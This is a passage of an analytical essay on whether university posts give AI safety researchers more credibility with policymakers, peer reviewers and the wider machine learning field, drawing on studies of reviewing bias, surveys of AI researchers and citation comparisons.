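Christiano is probably the best comparison for the professors. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. In 2023 he joined Bengio on the Taskforce's advisory board, and he later evaluated advanced models for the US government. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. OpenAI appointed him anyway. His strong research record gave him part of an academic's credibility without a university post.

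Organisations can build credibility in a similar way. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, started inside Christiano's center as ARC Evals. Under that name it evaluated models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and the UK Taskforce chose it as a partner in 2023. In March 2025 METR reported that the length of tasks AI systems could complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take human experts, had been doubling about every seven months. People in AI policy now cite this result widely.

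OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how, in November 2026, the company let METR and three other organisations, none of them universities, assess its safety work from the inside. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found the arrangements much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. Even so, few professors can study a leading company's systems from the inside, and METR earned that access through years of useful measurements.

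A compelling story can also reach senior politicians. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the result. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, was a former OpenAI researcher. The next month the US vice-president, JD Vance, said in a New York Times interview that he had read it. No US policy is known to have changed because of the scenario.

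ControlAI, a London campaign group, persistently asked UK parliamentarians for meetings and briefed them one by one on the risk of extinction. By the end of 2025, more than 100 of them had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Parliamentarians can sign such a statement without voting for anything, so it counts for less than a law, but it is more public support than most professors have won from legislators.

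Yanni Kyriacos, who organises AI safety activities in Australia, got a meeting with the country's assistant defence minister by sending a single email. Kyriacos asked him to write to the minister responsible for AI in favour of a national AI safety institute, and the assistant minister agreed. Kyriacos concluded that advocacy "might be the lowest hanging fruit in AI Safety". One success is weak evidence for that, because people whose emails get no reply seldom write about it, and a promise to send a letter is a small step.

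Kyriacos also reported that the heads of two Australian organisations, Good Ancestors Policy and Harmony Intelligence, had spoken to a Senate committee on AI. The Australian government lists both organisations as contributors to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report. People without university posts can therefore also contribute to the most academic of these projects, though in a supporting role.

### What the successful cases have in common

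Bengio, the California group, Kolter, and Krueger at the Taskforce all took jobs that someone in power had already decided to create. Their credibility helped them get those jobs, which then gave them a chance to shape the details. The extinction statement is the exception, since nobody in power had asked for it, but it committed its signatories to very little.

Most of these professors had also built their reputations long before they had the chance to influence policy. Bengio and Li were famous for research unrelated to safety, and Kolter was running a department. Only Krueger resembles the new hire that a funder might pay for, and his contribution is among the hardest to separate from other people's. A professor in a typical new post is therefore likely to achieve much less than Bengio did.

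These cases were also selected because the professors had some effect on policy. Nobody has counted the professors with similar records who advised governments and changed nothing, so the cases can't show how often credibility leads to influence. Bengio's record suggests that circumstances matter too. He called for a pause in 2023 and supported SB 1047 in 2024, and neither effort succeeded. In the same two years, he was leading the international report with the backing of about 30 governments. His credentials were the same throughout, but the governments had asked for the report, and it didn't require companies to do anything.

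## What an academic post changes in peer review

An academic post should matter less to peer reviewers than to policymakers, because reviewers can check at least some of a paper for themselves. But reviewers' decisions are inconsistent enough that an author's standing could tip them. When the machine learning conference NeurIPS put some papers through two parallel reviews, the results implied that a second round would have accepted only 38 to 64 per cent of the papers accepted in the first.

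### How a conference chooses its papers

The main machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, while AAAI covers AI more broadly. ICLR (2026) received 19,525 valid submissions for its 2026 meeting and accepted 5,355, or 27.4 per cent. Procedures vary, but a paper usually goes through these steps:

1. The authors submit it, at most of these conferences without their names, and the organisers throw out papers that break the rules.
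2. The organisers assign it to reviewers who work on similar subjects. Some conferences first let reviewers bid for the papers they would like to read.
3. Several reviewers score it separately and write comments. ICLR's 2026 scale ran from 0 (strong reject) to 10 (strong accept).
4. The authors reply, and the reviewers can change their scores.
5. An area chair, who oversees a batch of papers, weighs up the reviews. High or low scores leave little to decide, so area chairs have most discretion over borderline papers.
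6. The programme chairs, who run the whole process, settle the final list.

If a conference shows authors' names to reviewers, the names can influence them from the stage when they bid on papers to review. If it hides the names, a reviewer may still recognise a paper from its preprint. Experienced authors also know what reviewers expect, and many serve as reviewers or area chairs themselves. A publication record can also affect how many papers someone may submit. For 2027, ICLR is limiting each author to 20 papers, and "new authors", a category that depends on past publications, to one.

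### What a famous name is worth

In *Nobel and novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) measured how an author's name affects peer review, using a finance paper by two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua. Smith had won the Nobel prize in economics and had about 54,000 citations, while Inoua was an early-career researcher with 42. A journal editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and the team varied which author's name they saw, if any. Nobody had posted or presented the paper before, so reviewers couldn't look up who wrote it.

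The cleanest comparison covers 313 reviewers who had all accepted an invitation that named no author.

| Name on the manuscript | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor revision |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

The penalty for being unknown is less certain than the bonus for being famous. In another part of the experiment, the invitation to review named either Smith or Inoua. Among people who replied, 38.5 per cent of those invited to review for Smith agreed, compared with 28.5 per cent for Inoua. Inoua's reviewers were milder than those who had received anonymous invitations, and his disadvantage compared with anonymous review was no longer statistically significant, while Smith's advantage remained.

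Smith and Inoua worked at the same university institute, so the experiment measured the effect of personal fame and did not measure the value of a university job. A new hire in AI safety is also much closer to Inoua's position than to Smith's.

The best experiment on the effect of an employer's name comes from a computing conference on web search and data mining. Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, gave each paper four reviewers. Two could see the authors' names and employers (single-blind) and two could not (double-blind). Single-blind reviewing multiplied the odds of a positive review by 1.63 for papers by famous authors, 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. For a paper with an otherwise even chance of a positive review, that would raise the chance to about 62, 61 and 68 per cent respectively.

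A leading company's name seems to have helped a paper at least as much as a leading university's, though the difference between the two may be chance. This is some evidence against Krueger's view that many academics distrust researchers from big technology companies, but academics may distrust those researchers on policy and not on web search.

The experiment has some weaknesses. Single-blind reviewers bid for 22 per cent fewer papers than double-blind reviewers and favoured top institutions in their bids, so the two groups may have ended up with papers for different reasons. Tomkins and colleagues also stopped the experiment before the reviewers' discussion, so we can't tell from it how many final decisions would have changed. Shah (2023) notes in *The role of author identities in peer review* that other researchers have questioned the experiment's design and statistical methods.

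### Double-blind review and preprints

Most major AI conferences now use double-blind review, which should remove much of this advantage. ICLR switched in 2018, and *Does double-blind peer review reduce bias?* (Sun, Danfa and Teplitskiy, 2021) compared scores before and after. The third of papers with the most-cited authors received lower scores after the switch, while scores for the rest did not change significantly. Acceptances hardly changed, probably because many of the famous authors' papers were good enough to be accepted anyway. A simpler statistical test found no effect on scores, so the result is suggestive at best.

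Preprints weaken the anonymity of peer review. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed reviewers for ICML 2021, and 36 per cent of the 753 who answered admitted searching online for a paper they were reviewing. Only 16 per cent of reviewers took part, so the true share could be quite different. In answer to a separate, mandatory question, reviewers said they had already come across only about 11 per cent of their assigned preprints from institutions in the top ten ranks, and 7 per cent of those from elsewhere.

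Learning who wrote a paper doesn't necessarily change a reviewer's mind. Shah studied a 2023 conference on theoretical computer science that revealed authors' names to reviewers once they had submitted a first review. Reviewers changed the score in only 7.1 per cent of the reviews he analysed, and the changes had no reliable connection with the rank of the authors' institutions. Reviewers may have been reluctant to revise a judgement they had already written down.

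Studies of ICLR disagree about whether preprints favour prestigious authors. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) matched 1,486 papers that had early preprints with similar papers that did not, using submissions from 2018 to 2022. In seven of their nine analyses, an early preprint changed the chance of acceptance by less than four percentage points, and in four of the nine the effect was not significant. Well-cited authors and those at highly ranked institutions did not benefit significantly more than others.

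*Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) looked only at borderline papers, where area chairs have the most say, and compared those that had an author at a top 25 computer science institution with those that had none. When reviewers' scores were equal and a preprint was online before the decision, area chairs accepted papers without such an author 3.4 percentage points less often. Without a preprint, the gap was 0.2 points. The overall gap in the years up to 2025 did not pass a strict test of statistical significance, but a gap of 2.8 points at ICLR 2026 did.

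That gap may be fair, since area chairs may notice strengths that the scores miss. Accepted papers from less prestigious authors later received fewer citations than equally scored papers from prestigious institutions. If area chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, we would expect the reverse. But prestigious authors also get noticed more easily, so citations are a poor guide to which papers were better.

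The effect on reviewers' scores is small too. In *Who Pays for Open Review?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) model an author's advantage when reviewers can see names as γ(r − r̄), where r is the author's reputation, r̄ is the average reputation among authors, and γ is the extra weight that reviewers give to a visible reputation. Authors with above-average reputations therefore gain at the expense of those below the average.

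They estimated γ from more than 18,000 submissions to ICLR 2026 by comparing how steeply scores rose with institutional prestige in papers with and without early preprints. Visibility widened the score gap between the bottom and top of their ten-tier ranking of institutions by 0.06 to 0.19 points on the ten-point scale, depending on how they combined the co-authors' ranks. They treat this as an upper limit because authors who post preprints tend to come from more prestigious institutions. The top tier also included OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so an author didn't need a university post to be in it.

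Zhao and colleagues then had five AI models score 600 of the submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the models gave the same paper 0.2 to 0.6 points more when the author was described as a well-known senior researcher rather than a less established one. Reviewers at major conferences now often use AI, so reputation could matter more if they give the model the author's name.

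These results suggest that moving from an obscure non-profit to a leading university would occasionally get a borderline paper accepted, mostly when a preprint was already online. A non-profit researcher could get much the same help by writing with someone at a leading university, since Ibrahim and colleagues counted a paper as prestigious if it had even one such author. For papers submitted to double-blind conferences, the university's name alone is a weak reason to pay for a safety professorship.

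### Knowing the form and setting the standard

An author's skill still shows when review is anonymous. Reviewers at these conferences typically want a clear statement of what is new, comparisons with strong existing methods, and experiments that isolate which part of a method produces the results. Someone who writes and reviews papers every year learns to anticipate reviewers' objections. This skill probably helps safety professors more than their names do. But people usually start learning it during a doctorate and can use it at a company or non-profit, so a professorship mainly provides steady practice.

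Double-blind review also seems to make a track record less necessary. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, a study of 71 computer science conferences, found that newcomers to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see authors' names. A safety researcher with no reputation therefore has a better chance at the main machine learning conferences, which are double-blind, than at a single-blind one.

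Established researchers have more influence when they help run a conference. Area chairs decide whether a careful test of an existing model is enough of a contribution or whether the paper needed a new method. That judgement matters for AI safety because much safety research examines how existing systems fail. But ICLR had 1,634 area chairs in 2026, according to its fact sheet, so each handled only about a dozen papers and had little influence over the field as a whole.

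Programme chairs have a wider reach. AAAI had a special track on AI alignment at its 2025 and 2026 conferences. The programme chairs in 2025 were Julie Shah of MIT and Zico Kolter, who now chairs OpenAI's safety committee. In its call for papers, AAAI said it wanted to present alignment problems as fundamental research questions "on the same level as more traditional AI capabilities research". It also gave the track its own review criteria, which can help a paper that a general reviewer would mark down for lacking a new algorithm.

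Kolter and Shah were in charge that year, but that alone is not enough to credit them with the track. People who are not professors can also hold these positions. Two of the three researchers who ran the 2017 experiment on web search papers had been asked to chair that conference's programme. Two of the three worked at Google, so at least one of the chairs did.

### The dispute over rigour

If professors help decide what counts as a contribution, it matters whether academic standards suit AI safety. In 2022, after about a year at Cambridge, Krueger argued that they mostly do. He thought researchers could bring ideas from outside the academic mainstream into universities by treating them with enough technical rigour. He considered work that met academic standards much more valuable, because machine learning researchers could take it up and because progress was much harder to judge without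 those standards.

Krueger mostly used "rigour" to mean formal definitions and proofs, or experiments that were well described, carried out and interpreted. He complained that safety researchers online had endorsed arguments that relied on unstated assumptions, such as that AIs will be "rational agents". He said machine learning researchers noticed this and thought less of the whole community.

Other researchers replied that academic standards also have drawbacks. One agreed that safety topics people call unpublishable can usually be published if authors explain and justify them better, but thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative work, which is a valuable source of ideas even though much of it will turn out to be mistaken. Another pointed out that people can see what a rigorous field has achieved but not the progress it missed by neglecting speculation.

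The second critic wanted to ask for clarity instead, because an argument can be clear without a proof or an experiment. Krueger answered that many questions about AI are very hard to discuss clearly without one or the other. For example, people argue about whether a system is "optimising" something, but the answer depends on exactly how they define or measure optimisation.

One participant suggested a compromise in which someone with a very new idea can present it loosely to find out whether it is promising, but somebody needs to make it precise once there is a large literature and people are talking past each other. This seems sensible, and it suggests that conferences are better suited to later tests of an idea than to its first sketch. A university post would then be most useful for safety ideas that are ready to test.

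There is little direct evidence on whether reviewers reject work because it is unusual. *Is novel research worth doing?*, a study of peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between a paper's novelty and its reviewers' recommendations. That is mildly reassuring, but novel journal articles normally still contain data or a proof, so the result may not hold for purely speculative arguments.

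Double-blind review could make such arguments harder to publish. Sun and colleagues found that the papers ICLR rejected after it began hiding authors' names received fewer citations than those it rejected before. They think reviewers probably became better at spotting weak papers. They also mention a less welcome explanation: famous authors could no longer use their reputations to "sell" new and risky ideas. If so, anonymity removes a professor's advantage in the cases where a safety researcher might most want to use it.

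Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that mainstream machine learning standards are too weak for safety claims. A typical paper demonstrates what a system can do and reports its average performance, but a safety researcher has to show what a system will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave. Rare failures may also matter more than the average. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification and a fuller account of uncertainty, with a scoring system for conferences, funders and laboratories.

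In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample was so small that the true share of papers with independent verification could be as high as 28 per cent. Even so, the pilot shows that acceptance at a conference doesn't guarantee that anyone else has repeated a safety paper's main experiment. Professors who run conferences could ask for such replication, though it would make safety papers slower and more expensive to produce.

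### Safety papers at the main conferences

Safety research is now visible at these conferences. PIRA Blog's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026) counted 225 papers on safety, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules) or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model fail). That was 10 per cent of the conference's papers on language models. It put 503 papers, or 22.3 per cent, under alignment or training on human preferences. The categories overlap, and much preference training aims to make chatbots more helpful, so adding the two counts would overstate the amount of safety research. This is one blogger's classification, and a stricter definition of safety could give a much lower figure.

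The 225 papers equal about 4 per cent of everything ICLR accepted that year. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which examines safety and ethics research at ten conferences, reports that NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI together accepted 15,501 papers in 2025, up from 5,279 in 2020. The number of safety papers could therefore have nearly tripled even if their share of the programme had stayed the same.

AAAI's alignment track has a broad scope. The first two papers listed under it in dblp's bibliography, *40th AAAI 2026* (2026), are about making language models more aware of risks and about explainable AI. Neither title mentions a loss of human control over AI. A place in the track shows that organisers accept alignment as a subject, but researchers can get a paper accepted without taking a position on extinction.

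The main conferences no longer seem to treat all safety work as illegitimate. The House committee members' complaint about unreviewed findings also applies less to peer-reviewed papers. A barrier may remain for arguments about future systems that nobody can yet test, but counts of accepted papers can't be used to detect it because they leave out papers that were rejected or never submitted. ICLR publishes its rejected submissions, so someone could at least check whether area chairs reject safety papers more often than other papers with the same scores.

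## How professors influence the wider machine learning field

Safety papers now appear regularly at the main machine learning conferences, and professors may have helped by making the subject respectable. The process would start with a few well-regarded researchers taking AI risk seriously in public. Their colleagues would then worry less that working on it would harm their reputations, and students would start asking for supervisors in the area. Eventually departments would add courses and posts, and conferences would invite safety papers.

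If professors draw other researchers into AI safety, a funder who pays for a safety professor also indirectly supports some of the research those people go on to do. But AI systems became much more capable as interest in AI safety grew, which could have drawn people to the subject without any help from professors.

### A theory of how new ideas take hold

Two sociologists, Frickel and Gross (2005), in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, tried to explain how a group of researchers changes the direction of a field. They describe such a movement as an organised effort to pursue a programme that goes against what the field expects of its members. It is always political, because it would change who gets attention, jobs and money. Muehlhauser (2014), in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*, lists the theory's four propositions:

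- A movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main direction of their field.
- It is more likely to succeed when its members can get resources such as funding, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- It does better when it has more places where members can spend time with potential recruits.
- Its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit the concerns of people already in the field.

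Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio had the status to criticize where AI was heading. Professors also see the same students for years, so they have time to interest those students in a new subject such as AI safety. Krueger urged safety researchers to present their ideas in rigorous machine learning papers, a form the field would accept.

The theory gives universities a clear advantage only in recruitment. A company scientist can have as much status as a professor, and usually has more computing power. The proposition about high-status people concerns how a movement begins, and AI safety has already begun, so one more eminent supporter probably adds less today than Russell did ten years ago.

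Frickel told Muehlhauser that new ideas don't succeed in science on merit alone, because the ones that win are those whose supporters build networks and alliances. If he is right, organising workshops and recruiting colleagues may matter as much as a professor's papers. But he and Gross offered their propositions as a starting point, and Frickel acknowledged that the case studies behind this kind of work reveal little about general patterns. The theory makes it plausible that professors influence the field, but a funder can't use it to estimate how much.

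### From fringe interest to hot topic

Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that some people were concerned about superintelligent AI, while others ignored the issue or considered it science fiction. A few established academics were already trying to change that. In a 2003 philosophy paper, Bostrom had popularised the thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and in 2016 Russell founded the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley.

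Krueger told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment, the study of how to make AI act in line with human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a Harvard researcher who studies how models work internally, likened the suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. By late 2025 she called safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, with no shortage of students. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, had risen about twentyfold in three years.

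Krueger and Saphra are well placed to notice such a change, but both work in or near the field, and neither measured it. A doctoral student at the University of Amsterdam gave a more specific example in 2023, in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. One faculty member there wanted to design a course that covered how to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and four others had started to read about existential risk with an open mind. The student attributed the growing interest to public attention and expected it to bring more academics and more conventional funders into the field.

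The subject can also change as it becomes popular. One reader replied to the student that, because of what AI venues tend to publish, most new money would go to problems with current systems, such as stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make a bomb, and little to controlling fully autonomous AI. A department can have many people working on "safety" in this sense and nobody studying extinction risk. A funder who cares mainly about extinction should check what a professor's colleagues and students work on before counting their research as part of the return.

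### Surveys of AI researchers

The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The respondents had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals. One question asked them to imagine machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to assign probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Another asked whether society should give AI safety research more or less priority.

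| Year | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | Wanted more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% | 49% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 69% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 70% |

The number of survey respondents who wanted more safety research rose sharply between 2016 and the summer of 2022. OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until that November, so ChatGPT can't have caused the rise, though earlier language models might have. It's also possible that nobody changed their mind, because the field grew very quickly in those years and many of the 2022 respondents would have been too junior to take part in 2016.

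The median estimate of extinction risk did not change in the 2023 survey, although Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had both begun to warn publicly about extinction a few months earlier, in the first half of that year. A median can hide some movement because people tend to answer in round numbers, but there is no sign here that famous professors persuaded the typical researcher that AI is more dangerous.

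Professors may have changed what researchers were willing to say. Nearly half of the 2016 survey respondents already wanted more safety research, yet Krueger remembers the subject as taboo then. People can keep a view to themselves because they think their colleagues would laugh at it. If that was common in machine learning, a respected professor could have made the subject much safer to discuss without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. That effect would not show up in a confidential survey.

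The wording of these surveys is controversial. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported criticism that the 2023 survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. AI Impacts' *FAQ* addresses such doubts by noting that everyone who completed the survey answered two of four versions of a question about outcomes like extinction. One version asked about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent for three versions and 10 per cent for the other, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words, though there could still be a bias in who replied.

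In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities at all, because this treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large preprint server. The response rate was 7.6 per cent, and they analysed 4,260 responses. Seventy-seven per cent of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations. One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

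Only about 3 per cent named existential risk, and another 4 per cent named alignment or control. Malicious use came first at 10.6 per cent, followed by misuse and misinformation. On a separate question, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

These results are compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 per cent and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. The open-ended question also makes every individual worry look rare, since even the most common one got barely a tenth of the answers. But the results do show that most researchers don't think of extinction unless someone brings it up, so safety professors who warn about it don't represent the typical colleague.

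O'Donovan and colleagues also review a survey of 2,352 AI scientists, in which 40.9 per cent saw both high risks and high benefits, about twice the share among the public. In another survey, of 475 members of the association that runs the AAAI conference, 77 per cent prioritised designing systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits over directly pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). Many researchers seem open to arguments about risk even if extinction isn't their main concern.

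AI Impacts carried out another survey in 2024. Katja Grace, who leads the series, wrote in July 2025 that the results should be out soon, in a reply to *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (AlexChalk, 2025). In the newest survey result, from November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This is a stronger position than wanting more safety research. But the earlier surveys asked different questions, so the new result can't show how quickly opinion moved.

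### Better models and more money

Better models probably explain much of the change in the field. Transformer links the growth of academic safety research to the spread of the idea that AI could transform society. AI Impacts found that researchers' expected dates for human-level AI moved 10 to 50 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, depending on the question. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during that period. Professors were also warning about AI's dangers then, but such warnings give people little reason to expect human-level AI sooner.

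Expectations about AI also seem to affect what researchers worry about. In the 2024 survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 5 per cent of those who thought AGI was inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1 per cent of those who didn't. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. They report that many leading researchers expect AI to have more impact than any previous technological revolution because it will be able to automate AI research. Researchers can reach that view by watching the models improve, regardless of what professors think.

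Company staff have also been prominent in the recent warnings. *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare* (ARY News, 2026) reported in July that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic head Dario Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow development. In September, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted Paul Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". A machine learning researcher who came to support a slowdown in the autumn of 2026 could easily have been persuaded by these people.

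Money has helped too. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into organisations and researchers preparing for transformative AI, including some at universities. Company salaries make safety a sensible career choice for students. In some cases the students and funders seem to have influenced the professors. In 2024, Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe described a rush into mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. They wrote that students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients had pushed some language researchers into the field.

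None of this rules out an effect from professors, and the explanations can work together. A student may become interested in safety because of ChatGPT but research it only because someone in the department can supervise them.

### How to isolate the effect of professors

New models reach every department at about the same time, while safety professors join different departments in different years. Researchers could therefore compare departments that hired a safety professor with similar ones that didn't, counting how many existing staff and students published their first safety paper before and after the appointment. The count should leave out papers written with the new professor, or it would mostly measure the professor's own output. Researchers could also look at departments that offered a safety professor a job but were turned down, since a department that wants one is probably already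 becoming more interested in the subject. If safety research grew as fast in those departments as in the ones that hired a professor, the professor made little difference.

Surveys could follow the same researchers over several years and ask what changed their minds about AI safety. People are not very good at explaining their own opinions, but the order of events would help show what influenced them. If a researcher became concerned soon after a colleague did, in a year without a major new model, that would be better evidence of personal influence than if they became concerned in the spring of 2023, just after GPT-4's release.

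Experiments could test whether a professorship makes a speaker more persuasive. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares opinions before and after an event at Harvard, using the wording of the 2023 extinction statement. In a July 2023 poll, 70 per cent of 1,001 American voters agreed with that statement, but only about 40 per cent of 273 Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. A before-and-after survey can detect a change of opinion, but attendees have chosen to come, and any change could be due to the arguments rather than the speaker. To measure the effect of a professorship, organisers would have to keep the talk the same and vary how the speaker is introduced, with audiences of machine learning researchers, who may care less about titles than the public does.

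### Citations of company and university papers

Citations offer another way to compare universities with companies. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers from January 2020 to March 2025 on generative AI, which produces text or images. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and Washington). The study classed 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability, with the help of a language model.

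Credit for each paper was divided among its authors' employers. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, the company got half a paper and half the citations. By this measure, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities. The companies' lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing models, while the universities were much stronger on ethics and bias.

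The pattern was similar across all generative AI research. The universities produced more than twice as many papers as the companies, but the companies' papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the universities' papers. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most-cited 1 per cent. Their data left out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations and would have raised OpenAI's citation total for generative AI by nearly three-quarters.

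These figures are good evidence that researchers use the companies' work more, which matters to a funder because a widely used method can set the direction of a field. They are weaker evidence about whose opinions influence researchers. Researchers cite a paper because they used its method or compared their results with it, and sometimes because they think it is wrong. They can cite OpenAI's training method regularly without thinking about the risk of extinction from AI.

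Citation counts also miss earlier contributions to the research. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure originality, and that universities often establish the basic ideas that companies refine. Many of the companies' authors trained under professors, and the count doesn't capture that influence. The six universities don't include Montreal, where Bengio and Krueger work, or any in Britain, so the count is of little use for judging the most prominent safety professors.

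Strauss and colleagues also offer the interpretation that concern about existential risk spread through the companies' research and "eventually academia too", by way of centres such as Russell's at Berkeley. That would reverse the usual account, in which professors persuade the field. But they also credit Russell and Bostrom with connecting technical alignment research to formal models of extreme risk. Professors seem to have helped start the movement, and companies then provided much of its money and its most-used papers.

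### A proposal for scientific consensus at NeurIPS

Professors might have more influence on machine learning if the field had a way of reaching collective positions. Rishi Bommasani, who led the writing of California's expert report, wants NeurIPS to provide one. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) distinguishes between producing evidence, summarising it and forming a consensus about what it means. Universities and companies already produce evidence, and Bengio's international report summarises it, but Bommasani argues that nobody had an established process for forming a consensus. He wrote before the United Nations set up its own scientific panel on AI, which might eventually provide such a process.

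He argues that NeurIPS can bring the field together and speak for it. More than 16,000 people from many branches of AI attended in person in 2024, and few scientific venues are better known. He considers the international AI summits too political to do this. At the first summit, in 2023, US vice-president Kamala Harris talked about the full range of AI risks, while in 2025 her successor, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety.

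Bommasani takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. Governments and other organisations nominate its experts, who meet repeatedly and try to agree through discussion rather than by voting. When they can't agree, they use standard terms to express their uncertainty and publish the dissenting comments. Governments edit the summary for policymakers line by line, but the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science.

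NeurIPS would start with cheap trials. A standing group could work on consensus all year and present its conclusions at the conference. NeurIPS could also run a one-year track for papers that survey researchers' views or reconcile conflicting evidence, and it could hold debates and survey the community before and after them. The surveys would show whether the debates change researchers' minds, which is the evidence missing on professors' influence.

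Bommasani suggests two subjects. One is which tests of AI models are reliable enough for a law to depend on. The European Union's AI Act requires some companies to use "state of the art" evaluations, but researchers haven't agreed on which ones qualify. The other is how lawmakers should decide which models or companies a law covers. Many proposals base this on the amount of computing used in training, as SB 53 does, but researchers disagree about how well that tracks risk.

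He expects many researchers to object that policy is not the job of a scientific conference. He answers that NeurIPS already forms scientific consensus through peer review, accepts papers on policy and has widened its scope many times since 1987. He would also keep to questions that depend on technical knowledge and avoid broad ones such as whether to regulate AI at all. This answer is reasonable for the choice of tests but works less well for thresholds, because a law's threshold determines which companies have to obey it.

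Bommasani answers the objection that AI researchers disagree too much by noting that climate scientists also disagreed strongly and reached a consensus only after sustained effort. People who disagree about the largest risks can still agree on better ways to measure them, or on what evidence would settle the matter. The comparison with climate science is slightly too favorable, since climate scientists could already observe the physical system they were studying, while much of the argument about AI concerns systems that don't exist yet.

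Industry is a harder problem because companies pay for much of NeurIPS, and their staff attend in large numbers and hold some of its leadership positions. Bommasani thinks the conference could manage this as it handles conflicts of interest among reviewers. But a reviewer can step aside from one paper, while a company scientist has an interest in almost any rule about advanced AI. Professors with no company ties would therefore be valuable in setting such rules, though many machine learning professors also take company money.

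Consensus might not help people who are worried about extinction. Bommasani notes the criticism that the IPCC plays down extreme outcomes because it seeks agreement, and says AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. Because so few researchers name existential risk as their main worry, a NeurIPS consensus might barely mention it. Safety faculty could still use the process to get agreement on which tests of dangerous abilities to trust, which regulators need to know regardless of what researchers think about extinction.

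## Whether credibility arrives sooner than research results

Some researchers expect superintelligent AI within a few years, so a funder needs to know how soon a university post will pay off. Research can take a long time to change anything, while a famous professor may be able to meet a minister next week. It is tempting to conclude that credibility arrives before research results, but that runs together four delays:

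- the time to a first paper on AI safety
- the time until research changes practice, when a company, regulator or other researcher does something differently because of it
- the time to acquire standing, meaning a reputation that gives someone academic credibility beyond the people they work with
- the time from standing to influence on a decision

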